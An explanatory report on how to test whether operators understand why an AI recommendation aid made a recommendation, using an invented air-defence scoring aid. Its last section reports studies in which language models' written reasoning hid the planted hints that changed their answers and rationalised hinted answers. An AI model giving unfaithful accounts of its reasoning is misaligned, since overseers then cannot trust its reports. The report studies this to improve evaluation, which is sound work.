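# Measuring whether users understand the basis of AI recommendations

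## What it means to understand why an AI made a recommendation

A recommendation aid is an AI system that proposes a judgement or an action and leaves the decision to a person. Employers use such aids to rank job applicants, and armed forces use them to pick out possible targets. The person may accept the proposal, reject it or look for more evidence, and a sensible choice depends partly on why the aid proposed it. But a person can approve a recommendation with one press of a button without knowing why it was made, and the approval does not show whether they traced it back to its inputs or read only the headline on the screen. Tests of understanding try to distinguish these cases. Their methods come partly from explainable AI (XAI), the research field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people, and partly from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, which has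 long been used in aviation and military training.

Members of the US Congress heard testimony on this problem on 16 September 2026, at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, in testimony that Military Times reported. She argued that the person who makes the final decision may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the system. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, added that complex systems can make it hard to reconstruct afterwards how a recommendation came about. This makes it harder to test operators' understanding, because marking their answers requires an independently established account of what produced the recommendation. Mysyshyn's point limits what such a test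 can prove, since an operator who understands a recommendation perfectly but has only four seconds to act on it still has very little control.

### An invented air-defence aid

The aid described here is invented and much simpler than a working system. It scores each radar track (the record of one aircraft's movement) on four inputs. A track gets 3 points if the aircraft's transponder (a radio that answers radar queries with an identity code) does not reply. It gets 1 point each for flying off the published airway, descending, and flying fast. The aid recommends "treat as hostile" at 4 points or more.

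An aircraft whose transponder replies can score at most 3 points, for being off the airway, descending and flying fast, so the aid never flags it. A silent transponder also scores 3 points on its own, so the aid flags a silent aircraft only if it is also off the airway, descending or flying fast.

Suppose an operator who has watched the aid for some weeks concludes that it flags aircraft that are fast and descending. This conclusion is wrong but easy to reach, because both features do add points, and if most of the silent aircraft in training happen to dive at speed, every flag the operator sees will fit it. Four tracks show where the conclusion holds and where it fails.

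| Track | Transponder | Airway | Height | Speed | Points | The aid flags it? | Wrong reading predicts a flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | silent | on | descending | fast | 5 | yes | yes |
| B | replies | off | descending | fast | 3 | no | yes |
| C | silent | off | level | slow | 4 | yes | no |
| D | replies | on | level | fast | 1 | no | no |

Four yes-or-no inputs allow sixteen combinations, and the wrong reading gives the right answer for nine of them. A test with only tracks like A and D would give this operator full marks and would probably make the operator quite confident. Tracks B and C are discriminating items, which are questions where the correct mental model and a plausible wrong one lead to different answers.

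### Four things that approval runs together

An operator who approves the flag on Track A may understand the situation, the aid, or this particular recommendation, and may have considered the recommendation and agreed with it. Any of these can be true without the others, so the approval alone does not establish all four.

Understanding the situation means knowing what the aircraft is doing and what it may do next. Human-factors researchers call this situation awareness, and the engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the elements of the environment, comprehending their meaning, and projecting their state into the near future. XAI researchers have borrowed these levels, but they do not all apply them to the same thing. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), perception concerns the state of the world, while comprehension and projection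 concern the AI agent's decisions. In *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), which deals with self-driving cars, all three concern the AI: which decision it made, why, and what it will decide in the next similar state. A good situation awareness score therefore does not necessarily show that a user understands the AI, since an operator can report the height, speed and heading of every aircraft on the screen without knowing how the aid uses them.

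Understanding an AI aid in general means knowing how it turns inputs into recommendations across cases. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, call this global understanding ("How does it work?") and distinguish it from local understanding ("What did it just do?"). *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) draws a similar distinction in philosophical terms. It links explanations of single predictions to what epistemologists call understanding-why, and warns that a simplified model of the whole system may give a different type of understanding, perhaps one that rests on different mental processes.

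The basis of a recommendation is the set of inputs and the rule that actually produced it. For Track A, the basis is transponder silence (3), descent (1) and speed (1), against a threshold of 4. An operator may know the scoring rule but get this basis wrong because they missed that the transponder was silent. Another may read the three contributions off a display without knowing that the airway also counts, and so could not explain the recommendation for Track C. The gap between understanding the system and understanding one recommendation can be wider with real aids, because a user may be able to learn what mattered in one case without being able to understand the whole system.

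Agreeing with a recommendation is also different from understanding it. Suppose an airliner loses electrical power, stops replying and starts an emergency descent along its airway. It scores 4 and the aid flags it. An operator who understands the basis can see that a power failure would produce exactly these inputs, and may therefore refuse to treat the aircraft as hostile. The operator with the wrong reading approves the flag on Track A, and that approval may well be correct. Researchers call acting on an aid's recommendation reliance. Reliance can be right or wrong, and it does not require understanding. One common cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking other evidence.

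### Why a displayed explanation does not settle the matter

Many aids show an explanation of why they made a recommendation, but a user can see an explanation without understanding it. In *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) compare several definitions of an explanation from the literature. One counts information as an explanation only if it makes any representative of the target group understand. Under that definition, nobody in the target group could fail to understand an explanation, so there would be nothing to test. Leue and colleagues prefer a weaker definition, in which an explanation contributes to a person's understanding of something in a given context and for a given goal. They also argue that the definition should include the correctness of explanations.

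Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the basis of a recommendation. If the invented aid displayed "fast, descending" beside Track A, both words would be true of the aircraft and both inputs would have earned points, but operators would learn the wrong reading from the display. An operator who repeats an unfaithful explanation word for word has learned what was displayed but not how the aid reached its recommendation, so the answer key has to come from the basis.

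### Mental models

The operator carries a mental model from one track to the next, a working idea of how the aid reaches its recommendations. Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that good explanations help users form a good mental model, which in turn helps them trust the system appropriately and perform well with it. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a later version of the same work, calls this causal chain deficient as a psychological model but still useful for showing what needs measuring.

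That later version also warns that mental models are rarely complete, coherent, or even consistently correct. People protect them with what learning researchers call knowledge shields, which are arguments that let a learner keep a simple and misleading idea despite contrary evidence. When the aid does not flag Track B, the operator with the wrong reading might decide that the aid had a bad speed measurement that day. More experience with the aid will not necessarily correct a model protected this way.

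Researchers cannot inspect a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people say and do. Asking people whether they understand is a poor substitute because, according to the philosopher Henk de Regt, the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding (discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding*, 2021).

### Understanding as a set of abilities

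The most workable definition of understanding in the explainable AI (XAI) literature is based on what it lets a person do. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) complain that phrases such as "sufficient understanding", which they find in Article 14 of the proposed EU AI Act, don't specify who has to understand what, and for which purpose. They propose six groups of abilities: recognizing what an output means, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting what the system will do, intervening to change the result, explaining, and designing such a system.

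Speith and colleagues use the running example of a hiring manager who consults an AI ranking of applicants. To follow the ranking, the manager needs only to recognize that the system has put an applicant in tenth place. Clicking an approval button requires only this ability, and no insight into the system. The ability to design such a system is at the other extreme, and few people who approve recommendations will ever need it. The abilities that matter for an approver are in between. They include predicting the system's output, explaining it, spotting when it is wrong, and saying what change in the inputs would have altered it. Speith and colleagues show that researchers can test these abilities. In one study they cite, people worked out a decision tree's output for a given input and identified which values would have to change for the tree to classify the case differently.

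The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes understanding as a grasp of connections, whereas knowledge can consist of isolated facts. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) reports James Woodward's view that "grasping" amounts to being able to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?". In the Track A example, if the aircraft levelled off, it would still have 4 points and stay flagged. If its transponder began to reply, it would drop to 2 points and no longer be flagged. An operator with the wrong reading gets both answers backwards, even though they accurately described Track A as "fast and descending".

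Abilities are an imperfect measure of understanding, and their limitations affect how a test should be designed. One limitation is that people can perform well without understanding. Chen and colleagues, who are writing about machines, compare two systems that predict how far an object falls. One looks up stored observations and gets 83% of a test right; the other computes an idealized physical law and gets 76%. If understanding is equated with the score, the look-up table is better, but someone who cares about what is inside the system will prefer the equation because it captures how distance depends on time. A human operator can likewise memorize how the aid treated last month's tracks without understanding why. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) makes the related point that being able to replicate a process step by step does not imply understanding what lies beneath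 it. A clerk with a scorecard could add up the points for every track without knowing why silence should weigh three times as much as speed.

Speith and colleagues reply that lucky guesses and parroted answers don't count as real prediction or explanation, and that a careful test can expose both by asking for a reformulation or for predictions across a range of changed cases. This seems right, though the clerk would pass such a test. But the clerk does know the basis in the sense that matters here, which is knowing which inputs and which rule produced the recommendation. The clerk doesn't know whether the rule is a good one, because judging that takes expertise in air defence. Speith and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that a person without domain knowledge may be able to explain an output but not assess it.

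People may understand why an AI made a recommendation without being able to show it. Explaining takes verbal skill, and an operator who allows for the AI's weaknesses in practice may describe them badly. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier et al., 2023) separates comprehension, or "knowing that", from enabledness, or "knowing how" to do or decide something. A written explanation mostly tests comprehension, while a simulator exercise tests enabledness more, so a person's results on the two may differ even if both tests are sound.

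A more radical proposal, which Speith and colleagues attribute to a critic named Krishnan, is to stop trying to define understanding and instead measure the outcomes people want from it. For recommendation aids, this would mean checking whether operators make good decisions. But an operator who approves every recommendation will make good decisions as long as the aid's recommendations are good. Measuring decision quality on ordinary days therefore cannot distinguish this operator from one who would have caught the failing airliner.

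Philosophers disagree on whether a person's model must be true in every part to count as understanding. Those who think it need not be cite idealizations such as the frictionless plane, which are false but help people understand. An operator's belief that the aid "flags anything silent" is similar. It is wrong for one of the sixteen input combinations (silent, on the airway, level and slow), but it correctly identifies silence as necessary for a flag. The belief that the aid flags anything "fast and descending" is wrong for seven combinations and leaves out silence. A test therefore needs to grade how far, and in what direction, an answer departs from the actual basis of the recommendation.

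No single method tests all of these abilities. *Measures for explainable AI* lists eleven ways to elicit a user's mental model, each with its own drawbacks. For example, prediction tasks are quick but need a clear rationale for the choice of cases, and error-spotting tasks work only if someone has put in errors for users to find. The kinds of test below suit people who have to act on an aid's recommendations.

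| Kind of test | Ability it samples | Example with the invented aid |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze probe: the tester stops a simulation, hides the displays and asks a question | Keeping hold of the basis in the middle of a task | "Which input gave Track A most of its points?" |
| Forward simulation: the person predicts the aid's output for a given case | Predicting | "Will the aid flag Track B?" |
| Counterfactual question | Saying what would change the output | "Track A's transponder starts to reply. Does the flag stand?" |
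| Explanation in the person's own words, marked against the answer key | Explaining | "Why did the aid flag Track C?" |
| Planted error in a simulator | Spotting a wrong recommendation and acting on it | A faulty receiver reports "no reply" for a descending airliner that is in fact replying |
| Confidence rating, added to any of the above | Knowing which of one's own answers to doubt | "How sure are you, from 0 to 100%, that the aid will flag Track B?" |

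## Why people's own ratings of their understanding are weak evidence

The easiest way to assess whether operators understand an aid is to ask them. Researchers have written many questionnaires for this, in which a person reads a statement such as "I understand the system's limitations" and rates how strongly they agree. This takes a few minutes and needs neither a simulator nor an answer key. But without an answer key, an operator who confidently misunderstands the aid can score as high as one who understands it.

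### The usual questionnaires

| Scale | What people rate | Sample item | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | The explanations that came with an AI system | "The explanations of how the trained model works contain sufficient details." | 8 items, 5 points |
| Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) | The situation and their own attention | Familiarity with the situation, from low to high | 10 ratings, 7 points |
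| Subjective Information Processing Awareness (SIPA) scale | How far they can follow a system's processing | "I understand how the system calculates the result based on the information." | 6 items, 6 points |
| Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) | Their understanding of a system, and its performance | "I understand how the system executes tasks." | 9 items, 7 points |

Hoffman and colleagues, who created the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system. By that definition, the scale works as intended when it gives a high score to someone who feels sure but is mistaken. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) used a version that also covers whether the explanations seem complete and help the user judge when to trust the model. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, object that the scale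 reflects what XAI experts find useful in an explanation and does not cater to untrained users.

SART, which comes from aviation, has ten ratings in three groups: the situation's demand on attention, the person's supply of attention, and understanding, which covers the amount of information, its quality and the person's familiarity with the situation. The total is understanding − (demand − supply), so it can change when understanding does not. In *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior*, inexperienced pilots flew in a simulator, and their mean total fell from 21.5 to 18.0 when they had to do a second task while flying. About 2.8 points of that 3.5-point drop came from the attention ratings, and the change in the understanding part was not statistically significant. Anyone who uses SART should therefore report the understanding part separately, though even that part covers understanding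 of the situation, not of the aid.

The SIPA scale is more relevant. In *Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness of Humans*, Schrills, Sieger and colleagues (2024) adapted Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to how a system handles information, with two items for each level. They tested the scale on 317 users of a German contact-tracing app and 230 users of Spotify. Its internal consistency was above 0.9 in both groups, which means that people who agreed with one item tended to agree with the rest, not that their answers were accurate.

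The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US Department of Defense, developed TOAST. Four of its nine items cover whether the person understands what the system should do, its limitations, its capabilities and how it executes tasks. The operator who thinks the invented air-defence aid flags fast, descending aircraft could honestly agree with all four.

Ratings also depend on things other than understanding. People tend to rate generously. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) describes two experiments in which participants rated how easy the AI system was to understand. The average was above 4 out of 5 in every condition except one, where it was slightly below. If nearly everyone answers "somewhat easy" or better, a tester can't learn much from the answers about who understood. Ratings of one quality also tend to match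 ratings of others. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people judged explanations in 30 scenarios, and scenarios rated highly on one quality, such as trust or completeness, were often rated highly on the others. A high rating for understandability may therefore partly reflect a general liking for the explanation.

Self-image also seems to affect these ratings. Schrills and colleagues gave their Spotify users a second version of the scale, intended to be in plainer language. Although the same people were rating the same feature, scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.52 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Scores on the plain version also rose with people's general enthusiasm for technology. Schrills and colleagues suspect that statements beginning with "I" led people to answer more about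 themselves than about the system, but readers cannot check this against the wording because the paper prints identical English items for both versions.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they can explain how a device works until they try. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they tested it. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zipper and a can opener. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation for each of four of these. They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's account, and rated themselves again.

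People rated their understanding higher before writing their explanations than afterwards. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (cooking pasta). Later researchers also found this overestimation in children and expert adults.

One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants operating instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio. The TOAST items mix these two kinds of knowledge, so an operator who knows very well what an aid should do, but nothing about how it reaches its recommendations, can still get a respectable average. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests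 that people may also feel they know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI. If so, an explanation panel could raise the ratings of operators who never read it.

In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues tested whether AI explanations lead people to overestimate their understanding. They gave people explanations of individual outputs, which were not enough to reveal how the whole system worked. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports that people still felt they understood, especially those with no expertise in the subject, and that their ratings dropped after a test of their mental model. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes the drop as consistent whenever people had to apply their understanding.

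Having people explain first and rate themselves second would help with operators whose knowledge is merely incomplete, because they would notice themselves running out of things to say. It would help much less with the operator who misunderstood the air-defence aid. That operator can explain the flag on Track A fluently and completely ("it was fast and it was descending") and would have no reason to lower the rating afterwards. Only a question with a known right answer, or the correct account itself, would reveal the mistake. Rozenblit and Keil's procedure included both, but a tester who has the material for them can mark the operators' answers instead of relying on self-ratings.

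Learning more can also leave a rating unchanged or even lower it. In *Better Together?* (2024), most novices who read explanations of an AI system rated their understanding the same afterwards as before, although they said aloud that it had improved. The paper suggests that the explanations filled some gaps but also showed people how much more there was to know, so they judged themselves by a higher standard. It also cites earlier work in which "white-box" explanations, which show a model's internal workings, raised people's test scores but lowered their self-ratings. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* reports a milder version, in which white-box explanations raised tested understanding but had no significant effect on the ratings. On either account, a researcher who collected only ratings would have missed the benefit.

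### How far ratings agree with tests

Human-factors researchers met this problem before AI researchers did. Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness*, pooled earlier studies to compare people's ratings of their situation awareness with objective measures of it. Endsley also developed the best-known objective measure, a form of freeze probe, so evidence from other groups is useful. In *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, Salmon et al. used three measures on people doing a military planning task: freeze probes, self-ratings after the trial, and interviews about critical incidents. No two of the measures correlated significantly, and only the freeze-probe scores correlated with how well people planned.

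The disagreement between ratings and freeze probes is better established than the accuracy of the probes. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a meta-review from January 2026, concludes that probes are the best validated kind of measure, but notes that the favourable evidence for the best-known probe method comes from one author's reviews.

The most recent figures concern AI literacy, meaning general knowledge of AI and skill in using it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) found three studies that gave the same people both a self-rating questionnaire and an objective test and reported the overall correlation between the two. It was 0.21 among 120 German-speaking adults, 0.04 among 514, and 0.05 in a sample of 2,131. The pooled correlation is 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156), which means that self-ratings account for about 0.3% of the variation in test scores.

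Poor tests don't seem to explain why people's self-ratings and test scores disagreed. In the sample of 514, the objective test correlated at 0.58 with another objective test of AI knowledge but at only 0.04 with the self-ratings. In a separate study with 83 participants, a test of generative-AI literacy predicted performance on tasks with such a system better than self-rated proficiency did.

Verí is right to be cautious about the pooled figure. All three studies come from one research programme and use the same family of self-rating questionnaires. The largest study carries 77% of the weight, but its published correlation and p-value are inconsistent with its sample size. Without it, the estimate roughly doubles to 0.107, and the confidence interval becomes so wide that it excludes almost nothing. The data are consistent with a weak relationship or none, but they can't establish its size.

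In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) surveyed and tested an independent sample of 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan. The questionnaire had statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices." The test put people in classroom situations. In one question, they had to pick which of four tasks called for a high "temperature", the setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. The twelve correlations between the four self-rating scores and the three test scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. The highest was between rated and tested grasp of concepts, where the questionnaire and the test were closest in content. Random error in short scales lowers correlations, but not by enough to explain why these are so low. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Even with the lowest reliability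 that Zhang and colleagues report for any test score, it raises 0.24 only to about 0.35.

The mismatches went in both directions. Zhang and colleagues sorted the teachers into six profiles, including a group of 43 who rated themselves high and scored low, and one of 59 who rated themselves low and scored near the average. A tester therefore can't correct self-ratings by subtracting a fixed amount for overconfidence. The profiles compare teachers with one another, though, so they show who ranked higher on one measure than on the other, not who was overconfident in an absolute sense. The effect of training is also unclear. When Zhang and colleagues analysed teachers with and without earlier AI training separately, they found overestimation only in the trained group, yet they also credit training with fewer extreme mismatches.

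General AI literacy is much broader than knowing why an aid flagged one aircraft, and people may judge their understanding more accurately on a narrow matter they have just dealt with. Silva and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They had 286 people answer reading questions with advice from a virtual agent, and people who rated the agent as more explainable also tended to perform better. But the participants saw the correct answer and their running score after every question, so they may have credited the agent's explanations because they were doing well.

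### Explanations that carry no information

Shymanski and colleagues ran an experiment that helps separate these possibilities, using placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but contain no new information. The idea goes back to Ellen Langer and colleagues, who showed in 1978 that people would grant a small favour for an empty reason, such as letting someone use a photocopier "because I have to make copies". For the invented air-defence aid, a placebic explanation might be "This track was flagged because its features together reached the level for a hostile recommendation", which is true of every flagged track.

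The 189 participants had to choose the age at which a person or couple should start drawing US Social Security pensions to get the largest total payout. The right answers came from an existing calculator. Participants were split into three groups of 63, practised on ten cases and then took a test of ten more without any help. During practice, one group saw no explanations. Another saw placebic explanations, such as that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual. The third saw what Shymanski and colleagues call actionable explanations, which gave a usable reason, such as that this person has a long lifespan and should file later to increase the monthly payments.

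| Group | Average test error (years) |
|---|---|
| No explanations | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.52 |

The actionable group made significantly smaller errors than the placebic group. The actionable group also earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than the group that saw no explanations, but its errors were not significantly smaller than that group's. The placebic group did no better than the group that saw no explanations.

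Despite this difference, the two groups that saw explanations gave the agent practically the same satisfaction ratings. An equivalence test put any gap at less than half a point on a seven-point scale. A developer comparing the two kinds of explanation by satisfaction ratings alone would have had no reason to choose the useful one.

The result is narrow because only one of the three statements behind that score mentions explanations. The other two are about enjoying the agent and working with it. Three other statements come much closer to self-rated understanding, including one that the explanations "helped me understand the scenarios better". Shymanski and colleagues could show neither a difference between the groups nor an equivalence for these three statements, so the experiment was inconclusive on them. The placebic group, which received empty explanations, was also no more satisfied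 with the practice session than the group without explanations.

People who rated the explanations as more helpful, the rating closest to understanding, made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32 with error). Here too, participants saw their errors after each case, and Shymanski and colleagues conclude that the ratings reflected how well people had done more than which explanations they had read, which also fits what Silva and colleagues found. Similarly, an operator may feel that they understand an aid because it has been right all week.

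The other studies that Shymanski and colleagues review have mixed results. Malin Eiband and colleagues found that placebic (empty) explanations raised trust in a recommendation system as much as real ones did. Mahsan Nourani and colleagues, however, found that people could tell meaningful heatmaps on images from meaningless ones, and their confidence differed accordingly. People may notice an empty explanation more easily when they can compare it with what they see for themselves.

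### What a rating can be used to claim

Defenders of self-ratings reasonably argue that feelings matter in themselves. McGrath et al. (2025) argue that people who distrust a trustworthy system may not use it, while misplaced trust leads to misuse. An operator who feels lost may ignore a sound recommendation, and one who feels well informed may not look for more evidence. Knowledge tests don't measure these feelings, and the obvious way to learn about them is to ask. Verí likewise holds that self-reports are useful for planning training and tracking changes in people's confidence, and cites a questionnaire about habits of checking AI output whose scores predicted how accurately people judged claims in a fact-checking task. People may report their habits more accurately than their knowledge.

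Whether self-rated understanding predicts behaviour needs checking in each case. In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) had 294 people sort pictures of bullets and empty casings, with an automated helper that was right either 90% or 60% of the time. Before each block of four pictures, people chose whether to sort them by hand or leave them to the helper, and the penalty for a mistake varied from 1 to 100 points. Their TOAST understanding scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with how their choices changed as the penalty rose. Porter and Fealing suspect that the random order of the penalties may have hidden a relationship, but the experiment does not support using the score to predict who will take over when the stakes are high.

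A rating can support the claim that operators felt better able to follow the aid after training, but not that they know why the aid makes its recommendations, and it should not count towards a pass mark. A higher rating also does not show that a new explanation display is an improvement. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that explanations should raise trust and satisfaction only where the increase is justified, so a good explanation of an unreliable aid might lower both.

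Ratings are most useful alongside a scored test. Schrills and colleagues propose comparing SIPA scores with performance to find people who misjudge their own awareness. An operator with a high rating and a low test score is likely to act on a misunderstanding without checking it, while one with a low rating and a high test score may need reassurance more than instruction. Operators have to give the rating before the test and any feedback, because both can change it. Confidence ratings for individual answers are a different measure, since the tester can compare each rating with whether the answer was correct.

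## Establishing what the recommendation actually rested on

A tester marking an operator's account of a recommendation needs an answer key that does not depend on the on-screen explanation. If the air-defence aid's recommendation rested mostly on Track A's silent transponder but the screen displayed "fast, descending", a tester who marked by the display would give full marks to an operator who cited speed and descent, and none to one who correctly cited the transponder.

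Establishing the basis independently is often hard. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones, which merely convince people. It attributes the difficulty of measuring faithfulness to the lack of a ground truth. Testers can use a model simple enough to read, build a known answer into the aid, change the aid's inputs and watch the output, or remove the inputs named in an explanation.

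### Reading the rule off a simple model

The air-defence aid has four weights and a threshold, so a tester can work out its output for all sixteen combinations of inputs and mark answers to any question about it with certainty. The same is true of a short decision tree.

Many aids are far more complicated. If a tester fits a simple model to a complicated aid's outputs and reads the rule off that model, the resulting answer key describes the simple model rather than the aid. If the two agree on 95% of cases, the key is wrong for the other 5%, which may well be the unusual cases the tester most wants to ask about.

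Even a readable rule shows only how the aid used the inputs it received. If a faulty receiver records "no reply" for an aircraft that did reply, the aid follows its rule correctly when it adds 3 points for silence. The key therefore has to list the values the aid received, which may differ from what the aircraft was doing.

### Building the answer in

A tester can also choose the rule first and train a complicated model to follow it. In a synthetic task, the tester makes up cases and labels them by a known rule. With a planted shortcut, the tester adds a giveaway to otherwise realistic cases. For example, the tester might label every training track from one radar station as hostile so that the aid learns to go by the station. Both methods also let the tester deliberately show people wrong explanations and see what they learn from them.

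The tester still has to check that the model learned the intended rule. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose as 100 imaginary people would. Each person made one kind of choice, such as between flats, and was assigned random weights from −100 to +100 for five attributes. The training data contained 50 choices per person but not the weights. The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices per person and estimated from these the weights it was using. The estimated weights correlated with the assigned ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. These correlations are high, but a tester should still use the model's learned weights as the answer key, because using the assigned weights would mean marking some correct answers wrong.

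The same experiment shows how well a model's own account can serve as an answer key. When Plunkett and colleagues asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, the reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Training on examples of accurate reports raised this to about 0.75. The original models, without the planted preferences, gave reports that were almost unrelated to the learned weights, so the trained models were not just guessing what most buyers want. However, a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, which makes them far too imprecise for grading users' answers.

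Planted rules may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that read a language model's internal activity. Tools of these kinds had helped auditors find quirks that researchers had planted in models, but the tested tools did not help predict what would change naturally occurring behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk stands out because it is unrelated to the text the model is processing, whereas the natural cause is usually an ordinary feature of that text. If the same is true of people, a trainee who spots a planted shortcut in an exercise may still miss a natural one on the job.

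### Changing one input at a time

A tester who cannot read the rule can change one input, rerun the aid on the same case, and record whether the recommendation changes. The results for Track A are below, and the last one comes from changing two inputs at once.

| Change to Track A | Points | Does the aid flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | yes |
| The transponder starts to reply | 2 | no |
| The aircraft leaves the airway | 6 | yes |
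| It levels off | 4 | yes |
| It slows down | 4 | yes |
| It levels off and slows down | 3 | no |

The flag depended on descent and speed as well as the transponder. An aircraft with a silent transponder needs one more point to be flagged, and descent and speed each supply one, so the flag remains if either is removed but not if both are. Changing one factor at a time therefore makes it look as if only the transponder mattered.

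Two inputs can also combine to create a flag. An aircraft that replies, keeps to the airway and flies level and slowly has no points. Silence would add 3 points and speed would add 1, which together reach the threshold, though neither does alone. No other single change would produce a flag either, so a tester who started from this aircraft and changed one input at a time would wrongly conclude that none of the inputs matter.

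The remedy is to test pairs of inputs as well, and larger groups where the tester suspects an interaction. Twenty yes-or-no inputs allow 20 single changes, 190 pairs and more than a million combinations, so testers usually cannot produce a complete key. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also object that most earlier faithfulness tests changed one feature at a time and so missed interactions. They compare real cases, drawn from existing datasets, that differ in at most two features. Using real cases also avoids the medically inconsistent records that an earlier method of editing cases produced when they applied it to breast-cancer patients.

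The wording of the question matters too. The answer is yes to both "Did the descent add to Track A's score?" and "Would the aid have flagged Track A without the descent?" But an operator who is asked only "Did the descent matter?" and takes it to mean the second question will say no, because the aid would have flagged the track anyway. The tester has to decide which question the answer key should be based on before anyone takes the test.

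### Removing what the explanation names

If an explanation names the inputs that mattered, removing them should change the output. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used this and similar checks, and found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the task.

The invented aid shows how an unfaithful explanation can pass a test that removes the inputs it names. If the display gives "fast, descending" as the reason for flagging Track A, the tester can check this by making the aircraft slow and level. The score falls to 3 and the flag disappears, which seems to confirm the explanation, although it omits the input that supplied most of the points. Removing the named inputs can show that they mattered, but not that the list is complete. The tester also needs a second test that keeps the named inputs and neutralises the rest. A fast, descending aircraft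 that replies and stays on the airway scores 2 and gets no flag, so speed and descent were not enough to trigger the flag.

The result of removing an input also depends on how the aid handles the gap. If the aid treats an empty transponder field as "no reply", deleting that field leaves Track A at 5 points, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the transponder did not matter. With text, deleting words can leave a sentence unlike anything in the model's training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.

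### Language models and their stated reasoning

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives a recommendation. This text is another output of the model and may not match what drove the answer, so it is not a ready-made answer key for testing users' understanding. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem whose prompt included the hint that the answer was 4. Analysis of the model's internal workings showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

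Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting a hint. If the model changes its answer when the hint is present, the hint influenced it, and they check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and again with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of them. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. In an earlier experiment with the same kinds of hint, which Young cites, the rates were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

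Young's keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working text but in only 28.6% of their final answers, so an operator who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. The figures don't establish this, since a short answer leaves out most of the working anyway.

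These percentages depend on what the classifier counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with users, agreement between classifiers fell as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Training can make models more likely to acknowledge what influenced their answers. *CRoS* (2026) gives an example in which seven versions of a model all switched from the correct next number in a sequence, 1, to 0, which a hint had suggested. Most justified the 0 without mentioning the hint, but two that had been specially trained mentioned it. Their answer was still wrong, so a recommendation can be unsound even when the model reports its basis honestly.

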